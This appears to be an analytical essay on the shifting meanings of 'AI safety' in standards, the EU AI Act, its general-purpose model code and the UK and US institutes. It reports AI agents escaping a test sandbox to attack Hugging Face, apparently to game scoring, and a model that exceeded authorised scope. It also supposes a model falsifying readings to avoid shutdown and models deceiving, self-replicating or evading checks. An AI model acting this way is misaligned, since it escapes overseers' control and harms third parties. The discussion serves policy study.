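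NIST treats validity and reliability as the base on which the other characteristics rest. This is hard to reconcile with the hospital system that was unreliable but harmed nobody. But the framework puts the ability to shut a system down under "safe", which most of the 2019 documents had not done. It also lists catastrophic risk among the cases in which development and deployment should stop until somebody can manage the risk. Each organisation still decides how much risk it will tolerate.

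ISO and IEC's terminology standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), calls a system robust if it maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, no system meets that definition. The vocabulary that NIST used has "a variety of circumstances" instead. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes three arrangements. In the example of the rotating blade, a camera could recognise a hand and stop the motor, an ordinary interlock could guard a machine that AI steers, or an AI tool could help engineers design the interlock. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) does set requirements, and auditors can certify that a company's management of AI meets them, but this doesn't establish that any particular product is safe.

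The British government's white paper of March 2023 recombined the terms in the first of its five principles, "safety, security and robustness". It says AI systems should function "in a robust, secure and safe way" throughout their life cycle, which is nearly word for word how OECD staff summarise principle 1.4 on their website. The white paper says that its principles build on the OECD's. Combining the terms may do less harm in Britain than elsewhere, because the government left existing regulators to apply the principles, and a medical device inspector, for example, already knows what safety means for those products. The arrangement works less well for a model that belongs to no particular industry. The white paper mentions existential risk from artificial general intelligence only as a low-probability danger for a central government team to monitor.

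The OECD revised its safety clause in May 2024. AI systems should now pose no unreasonable "safety and/or security risks", where the 2019 text had mentioned only safety risk. A new provision requires mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". Listing undesired behaviour separately is useful because it covers cases like the game-playing agent that ran past its coin, which harmed nobody. Somebody might want to stop a similar agent before it did anything more serious. The clause doesn't address the possibility that a system might have a reason to resist these mechanisms, but the revision brought the most widely endorsed safety clause of 2019 closer to covering loss of control.

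The OECD also added a sentence on protecting the integrity of information, so its safety principle now touches on disinformation, which the ISO and IEC definition of harm doesn't mention. The OECD moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle, but its commentary on principle 1.4 still presents them as the two ways to keep a system robust, safe and secure.

### From the guidelines to Article 15

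The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has the best-documented origins of all these texts. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it wrote that the minimum requirements were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" of its High-Level Expert Group. More than 350 organisations had tried out those guidelines. Recital 27 of the Act lists the group's seven principles, including "technical robustness and safety", though recitals explain a law's purpose and impose no duties.

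No article has that title, however. The drafters of the Act took the 2019 requirement apart.

| Part of the 2019 requirement | Where it went in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Article 15, as cybersecurity |
| Fallback plan | Article 15, as "backup or fail-safe plans" |
| General safety | Article 9, on risk management |
| Accuracy | Article 15, with a duty to declare accuracy in the instructions |
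| Reliability and reproducibility | Article 15, as consistent performance throughout the life cycle |

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The cybersecurity paragraph covers outsiders who corrupt the training data, tamper with ready-made components or craft inputs that cause a mistake. Machine learning researchers would call much of this robustness too. Under Article 15, a car that misreads a stop sign because of mud has a robustness problem, while a car that misreads it because a prankster put a sticker on it has a cybersecurity problem, though the weakness in the model may be the same.

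Article 15 requires developers of AI systems that keep learning while in use to eliminate or reduce feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if a system sends food inspectors mostly to restaurants in one district, the inspectors will find more faults there because they look there more often, and the system will learn to send them back.

Article 15 gives no figures. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. The technical standards meant to supply the detail are late. Since July 2026, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting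 the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

The word "safe" has little effect in Article 15. The pneumonia system could meet that article's requirements, because its predictions were accurate and could have been robust as well. Article 9 is more likely to reveal the danger, because it requires the maker to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody would still have to think of the asthma patients. The engineering sense of safety entered the Act through Article 9, which lists remedies in nearly the same order as ISO/IEC Guide 51, with safer design first. Article 14, on human oversight, adds a "stop" button, which was covered by a question in the 2019 checklist.

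*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) fits its recommendations to the Act's risk classes but does not keep these duties apart, again treating "safety and robustness" as a single principle.

### A camera over the blade

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit or policing, where the worry is mostly about people's rights. The second is through product law, when the system is a regulated product or a *safety component* of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body.

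The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A camera that stops a rotating blade when it detects a hand meets the first condition. Software that sets the blade's speed isn't intended to protect anyone, but it meets the second because a failure could start the motor while someone is cleaning the blade. Software that orders spare blades meets neither condition.

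The old definition contained both conditions but didn't explain what a safety function was. The European Parliament and Council feared that it would cover harmless software, so they excluded systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance, where no safety is involved. Providers state a system's intended purpose themselves, which could let them label too many systems as conveniences. A further paragraph limits this, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies whatever its provider calls it. The definition seems to miss components that are dangerous only when they work as designed. There can't be many of those, since most things that hurt people when they work can also hurt them when they fail.

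The omnibus has since taken machinery off the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements for AI into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* presents this as a way to reduce overlap between laws. If the Commission does this properly, a cook will be as well protected from the blade as before, by people who already understand machinery safety.

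### Models with "systemic risk"

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies use to build products. Legislators added such rules later. Some of these models carry "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though its provider can argue otherwise.

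Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. It doesn't require accuracy or robustness. In July 2025 independent experts appointed by the Commission spelled out these duties in the "Safety and Security" chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

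A signatory has to write a framework explaining how it will keep systemic risks "acceptable". It must identify and analyse the risks, decide whether each is acceptable and, if one isn't, add safeguards and repeat the process. It must do this at least before the model goes on the market. The signatory identifies most of the risks itself, but according to CSET it must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

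Appendix 1.4 of the code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed as possible causes. Yampolskiy and Fox would have recognised most of these concerns in 2012, but the High-Level Expert Group confined them to a footnote in 2019. A company that signs the code can still conclude that the risk is acceptable, but it has to assess the risk even if it finds the subject far-fetched.

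Recital 110 of the Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and says that international approaches have identified the need to pay attention to them, so this part of the law doesn't seem to come from the 2019 safety clauses. DeepMind and CSET had used the term "specification" for the match between a system's behaviour and its makers' intentions. That heading, which the earlier official texts left out, therefore did reach European law, through the provisions on the most powerful models. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, list the code among several recent legal texts that address loss of control, along with California's Senate Bill 53.

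The code's idea of "acceptable" risk and its repeated cycle of analysis and safeguards come from safety engineering. But Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society, while under the code each company proposes its own criteria and has to justify them. Companies are also expected to estimate when they will have a model that crosses into the next tier of risk, a kind of forecast that makers of machinery seldom provide. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework.

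The code separates safety measures, which concern how the model behaves, from security measures, which mainly stop people from stealing it. The security measures also cover a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers. Russell and colleagues put their "containers" under security in 2015 for the same reason.

### An infusion pump

Suppose an invented company, Calder, trains a language model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed at six times the product of the two:

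6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly five times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Calder sells access to the model as a chatbot. Calder also builds a hospital infusion pump in which a version of the model reads the patient's measurements and sets the dose of a painkiller. The dosing software is a high-risk AI system because a wrong dose can kill and the pump is a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

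An engineer from 2004 would understand every safety question Calder has to answer about the pump. The company must show that the doses are accurate, that a loose sensor won't cause an overdose and that an intruder on the hospital network can't change the rate. It also has to consider patients missing from the trial data.

Calder has to ask whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, and whether it might deceive the people who test it. These risks have little to do with painkillers. The code applies to the model, not the pump, although Calder must consider the kinds of software that people may foreseeably build the model into. Calder could base the first draft of its framework on a sample that METR (2025) wrote for a hypothetical developer, which has loss of control as one of its four main categories.

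Passing either assessment does not guarantee passing the other. The pump might dose perfectly for years even if the model inside it would give a terrorist useful advice when used as a chatbot. Or the model might pose no large-scale danger but be too unreliable to dose anyone. If Calder's press office announces that the product "meets EU safety requirements", a nurse and a biosecurity expert will take that to mean quite different things.

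Both duties can also apply to one event. If the model began sending false readings to its overseers so that they wouldn't switch it off, the pump would have a fault that endangers a patient, and the model would show the behaviour that the code lists under loss of control. Calder would probably answer to two authorities. The AI Office supervises the model, while the omnibus leaves national regulators in charge of some systems that have specialised supervision, probably including medical devices.

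If another company made the pump and only licensed Calder's model, the duties would fall on different firms. The pump maker would need technical information that only Calder has, and the Act requires the two companies to have a written agreement covering that information.

### Later for pumps, sooner for models

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. These are the main dates as of December 2026.

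| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models already on sale then, 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
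| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Legislators said they postponed the dates because the standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. The new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave the same dates on 3 December.

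The duties on catastrophic harm are therefore in force, but those derived from the main text of the 2019 guidelines are not. Ordinary product law already covers infusion pumps, which makes this gap less alarming. But if Calder first sells a type of pump in July 2028, all units of that type will stay outside the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

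The new ban uses "safety" in another way. It covers a general image generator if prohibited pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate "technical safety measures", such as filters or training the model to refuse. The test takes account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the phrase Guide 51 applies to machines, although the injury here is to a person's dignity. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

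Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the omnibus directs the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

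In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) cites a press report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about their recent incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders in the same newsletter calls attacks like the one on Hugging Face "loss-of-control incidents" and demands that the Commission be ready to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

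## What confusion followed when catastrophic risk was also called AI safety?

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act uses the same phrase. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the declaration at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain and the United States were soon running "AI safety institutes". The institutes mostly used "AI safety" to refer to risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control, while product regulators went on using "safety" to refer to injuries a machine might cause.

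### Bletchley and the first institutes

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and said it was best considered as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. This definition is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini later called the Safety Conception, and much wider than ISO and IEC's.

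The officials then narrowed the summit's agenda to focus on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, and on two risks, misuse and loss of control. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were best handled through existing international and national processes. Neither list included ordinary accidents, the main subject of the safety clauses of 2016–2019.

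The declaration uses "safety" in both senses. Early on, it lists safety with fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias among the issues to address in areas where people already use AI, such as housing, health and transport. The next paragraph describes "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments could therefore sign it whether they cared only about faulty products or only about superintelligence.

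That month, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the new institute's scope and named four areas for early tests.

| What the institute planned to test | Example | Where the principles of 2016–2019 usually put it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Helping someone acquire a weapon | Misuse, often outside the safety clause |
| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, loss of privacy | Fairness and privacy |
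| System safety and security | Users getting round a model's safeguards | Security |
| Loss of control | A model deceiving its operators or copying itself | Human control, or nowhere |

Robustness matters mostly in the third row, where it means that safeguards withstand a determined attacker. None of the four areas covers whether a system, such as a hospital's pneumonia system, gives accurate results in ordinary use.

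The officials also wrote that the institute would not designate any AI system as "safe". ISO and IEC similarly tell drafters of standards to avoid the adjective.

In the United States, NIST, which had carefully distinguished "safe" from "reliable" in its January 2023 framework, set up an AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. The institute's 2024 strategic vision was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. People who test infusion pumps and people who worry about human extinction could agree with both principles.

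### "Security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

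The institute's stated work did change, though. According to the same announcement, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its founding document had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in the second area. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making images of child abuse with AI.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave further reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and the department's work on AI assurance. He also warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, so the institute kept loss of control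 within its scope.

*Security*, the word Britain chose to replace *safety*, was also ambiguous. Engineers use it for protecting a system, but Kyle mostly meant protecting the country against people who misuse AI. A model whose files are perfectly guarded and that nobody has tampered with is secure in the engineers' sense, but it still endangers the public if it gives any customer who asks a working recipe for a nerve agent.

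The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, saw the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. It raised a concern about security in the engineer's sense, objecting that such systems are themselves open to cyber attack and so can endanger national security. The government had described the laboratory's role as assessing the risks of frontier AI, not deploying it, so AI Now was predicting where the partnership would lead.

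### "Standards and Innovation" in the United States

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name.

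The centre would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models. Its new tasks would be to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its national security tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

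A focus on "demonstrable" risks makes sense for a testing body, but it favours some risks over others. An evaluator can show today that a model finds flaws in software. Nobody can demonstrate in advance that people will one day be unable to stop a model, although an evaluator can look for warning signs, such as a model that deceives its operators. Loss of control isn't on Lutnick's list, but the list is open-ended and doesn't rule it out.

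Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece that July, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition with other countries. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The centre's work over the next year or so supports MacKenzie more than Carvao. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often removed safeguards so that evaluators could see what a model was capable of. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that the centre still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".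 But Edwards also reports that the agreements the centre signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI plan.

The centre also took on work that a safety clause written in 2018 would have covered. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes an agreement under which the centre helps federal agencies measure how secure and reliable their AI tools are, and how well the tools suit each agency's work.

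The centre's influence then shrank for reasons that had little to do with its name. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor role when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

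By November 2026 the centre, which tests existing products, had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. In 2016 the White House had used the word only for machines far beyond human ability, and advised that such machines should have little impact on policy.

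The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a version of the same story, still uses the phrase "U.S. center for AI safety", 17 months after Lutnick removed "safety" from the office's name. The story is about the centre's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

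### "Measurement" abroad

The institutes' international network also changed its name. Ten members, including the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco in November 2024, with research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its priorities. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its membership stayed the same, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and to keeping the science of evaluation in step with the technology.

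The new name describes a method but does not specify what the members will measure, which could be accuracy, resistance to attack or a tendency to deceive. That may have suited a group whose British member now worked on "security" and whose American member no longer used the word "safety". The group's work seems to have changed less than its name. Common best practice in testing was already one of its aims in 2024, and the members later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

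### Too much catastrophe, or too little?

Some critics thought that the focus on catastrophe had left other harms out of "safety". In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?". They argued that technologists alone shouldn't decide which harms count, and that a technical fix is not enough when a system's effects depend on the society that uses it.

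Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies took over the vocabulary of safety-critical engineering but replaced its methods and its limits on acceptable risk with speculative threats. Her call for the discipline that engineers already had is separate from Lazar and Nelson's call for "safety" to include more people and more harms, and a ministry could satisfy either without satisfying the other.

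Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that if people come to believe AI safety means preventing extinction, those who doubt that danger may resist safety measures of every kind.

Events in Britain partly support the critics. The summit left bias to other forums, and 15 months later the institute dropped it as well. The government replied that others were already working on bias and the summit shouldn't duplicate their work. The institute's founding document also says that only governments can run tests on matters of national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university can't easily get the classified information needed to judge a recipe for a weapon, though it can measure whether a hiring system discriminates. This is a good reason for a state institute to start with weapons, but a weaker reason to include loss of control, which outside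 researchers also study.

The division of labour works only if people working on present harms have enough money and attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that work on unlikely disasters uses up talent and funding that could help people whom AI already harms. They describe the argument but do not try to measure whether any money moved.

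The opposite complaint is that an institution can call a system safe because it is robust, without asking whether people could stop it. Thomas Metzinger came close to this complaint when he criticized the European guidelines of 2019 for ignoring long-term risks. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that techniques tested on weak systems could give false confidence. Under the tests for US federal agencies, for example, an office could find a tool secure, reliable and well suited to its work without asking whether the tool would hide a mistake from the person supervising it.

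Those are probably the right tests for a program that drafts letters, but not for one that can also send them, move money and change its own instructions. The complaint also fits some company principles better than it fits the institutes. Microsoft's 2018 clause does not separate safety from performing as designed, whereas Britain's institute included loss of control from the start and declined to certify anything as safe. To support the complaint against a public body, a critic would need a case in which officials declared a system safe because it was reliable and then lost control of it. The institutes' published aims contain no such declaration.

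Both complaints can be true. A body that tested models only for their ability to help with hacking or poisoning would neglect biased hiring as well as loss of control. Lutnick came close to describing such a body with his three examples of "demonstrable risks".

### What researchers publish under the name

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, to find out what AI safety research consists of. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI.

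Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered problems caused by noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing because somebody mislabelled part of its training data. Next came lack of monitoring, misspecified systems and lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that don't match what people want. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the papers on systems that resist correction and the few that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

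The method favours that result, because a search for "robust" will find papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all web forums, such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. They acknowledge these limits. Their review is good evidence that a large peer-reviewed literature about safe AI has little to do with extinction, but much weaker evidence about the people who call themselves AI safety researchers. The search closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review can't show how the summit affected the field.

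In a study published in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller looked at who works with whom. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to filter 102,329 papers presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then checked the matches with a language model. They classified the remaining 6,442 papers by keyword as safety alone (2,874), ethics alone (2,959) or mixed (609). Their author network included the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers.

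Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. For researchers in safety the figure was 73.5%, and for those in ethics 68.2%. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but it follows if authors who work on both subjects are left out. Take 100 collaborations between the camps. If these are 26.5% of all collaborations involving a safety researcher, there are about 277 within safety, and the same reasoning gives about 214 within ethics. The overall share is then

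(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

The match suggests that the headline figure excludes the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The camps are real, since pairing the remaining authors at random would put only about half of collaborations within a single camp. But most people who publish regularly on these subjects don't belong exclusively to either camp.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors. Their measure of distance is stronger evidence of a divide, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5%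 under random labels.

Roytburg and Miller put robustness and existential risk in the same camp, so their study doesn't measure the split between the two meanings of "safety". A researcher who studies blurred photographs and one who studies deceptive superintelligence both count as "safety". Their other camp, ethics, is mainly about fairness, accountability and transparency. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, also writing in 2025, trace it to aviation and medicine.

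### Sorting by intent

To resolve the confusion, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, data or surroundings. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against *intentional* attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. In a simplified version, Alice sends the digits 4, 2 and 7, followed by their sum, 13. If noise on the line turns the 2 into an 8, Bob adds up the digits, gets 19 and knows something went wrong. But if an enemy, Eve, changes the 4 to a 9, she can also change the sum to 18, and Bob will notice nothing. The sum can reveal accidental errors, but to guard against deliberate changes, Alice has to calculate the check with a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

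This is a strong argument for distinguishing the two terms when people choose tools. Lin and colleagues also accept that each kind of failure can lead to the other. A hijacked car may crash, and a model that accepts its inputs too readily is easier for an attacker to manipulate. Measures can also conflict, since publishing how a system works helps both attackers and people looking for faults.

The definitions leave a gap. In the earlier example, a model gives any customer a recipe for a nerve agent. The customer intends the harm, so it isn't clearly a safety failure. Nobody has attacked the model or got round a safeguard, so it isn't a security failure by the formal definition either. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute listed this kind of misuse first. Lin and colleagues also put existential risk from misaligned systems under safety. If Britain adopted their terms, the institute's name would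 no longer fit its work on loss of control.

### Two events of 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for any such scheme. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents that were supposed to be isolated, but many of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

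For Hugging Face, this was a security failure, because an intruder deliberately interfered with its systems. Whether the intruder was a person made no difference to the company's defences.

Whether the agents were unreliable depends on what OpenAI's specification required. If it told them to stay inside the test, about 58% of them violated the specification. If it merely assumed that they couldn't leave, the harm was at least partly permitted harm, as with the hospital system that followed a bad rule perfectly. "Unreliable" is also a poor description of the danger, because it applies equally to a chatbot that gets its sums wrong, while these agents were dangerous partly because their technical performance was so good.

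The case for calling it a *loss of control* rests on the dates. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then it couldn't constrain them, because it didn't know it needed to. Once it knew, it moved to contain them. This was less than the permanent loss of control that Yampolskiy and Fox feared. It is probably best described as a temporary failure of control at OpenAI that caused a security failure at Hugging Face.

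How this incident is sorted by intent depends on whether an agent can be an adversary. If it can, this was a security incident. If only people can, as in Lin and colleagues' examples (hackers, criminals, states and insiders), it was unintended harm and belongs under safety. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already faced this problem in 2015, when they put attacks from "within" a system under security.

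In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised it to do.

The word "reliably" fits here because staying within scope is a requirement. If a model stayed within scope in 99.9% of tasks, to use an invented figure, it would still exceed its scope 1,000 times in a million tasks. Most of these lapses might be trivial, such as opening the wrong file, but a few might resemble what happened in July. The July incident was a failure of reliability, but the requirement the model failed to meet was about control. Such lapses don't require an outside attacker, so this isn't primarily a security problem. People also hadn't lost control of the model as a whole, since OpenAI could decide not to release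 it.

The engineering and catastrophic senses of "safety" are therefore easier to combine than the arguments about them suggest, provided that the specification limits what the model may do. But a failure rate doesn't show in what circumstances a model exceeds those limits. Random lapses are easier to catch than lapses that happen whenever the limits get in the way of a task, and a more capable model may be better at getting past the checks.

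### Did the ambiguity change any decisions?

"AI safety" can have two meanings without causing trouble. It is harder to find a case where confusion between them changed an institution's mandate, funding or decisions.

The British renaming comes closest. The institute's scope included bias in 2023 but no longer did in 2025. Kyle cited public expectations as one reason, and the announcement said the focus would be "clearer than ever", which suggests that ministers thought the old name was unclear. But Kyle didn't name any project that ended, and he may simply have preferred security as a subject. The renaming also came a few days after a Paris summit that the French had named the AI *Action* Summit, so "safety" was already losing favour as a label.

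The American case is weaker. A new administration changed the institute's mandate, and Lutnick's complaint was about censorship and regulation. He may have been reacting to another meaning of "safety", policing what chatbots and websites are allowed to say. The British announcement also specifically mentioned freedom of speech. Neither government said it had come to associate the word with restrictions on speech, but if both had, an office that tests models for help with biological weapons may have suffered for an association it did little to create.

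The organisers of the Bletchley summit chose a narrow agenda and explained it in the introduction, but someone who read only the title might have expected a summit on every kind of AI safety.

The American and British budgets differ greatly, but no one has linked the difference to the word "safety". The Associated Press reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In July, Transformer had put the ratio at almost six to one and reported that the British institute had more than three times the staff. The British institute was the better funded after both had dropped "safety" from their names. Meeting minutes or a memo would be needed to show that officials cut work on reliability because they took "safety" to mean catastrophe, or cut work on catastrophic risk because they took it to mean reliability. The reasons on record are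 national security, competition with other countries and, in the case of the director who lasted four days, partly dislike of his former employer.
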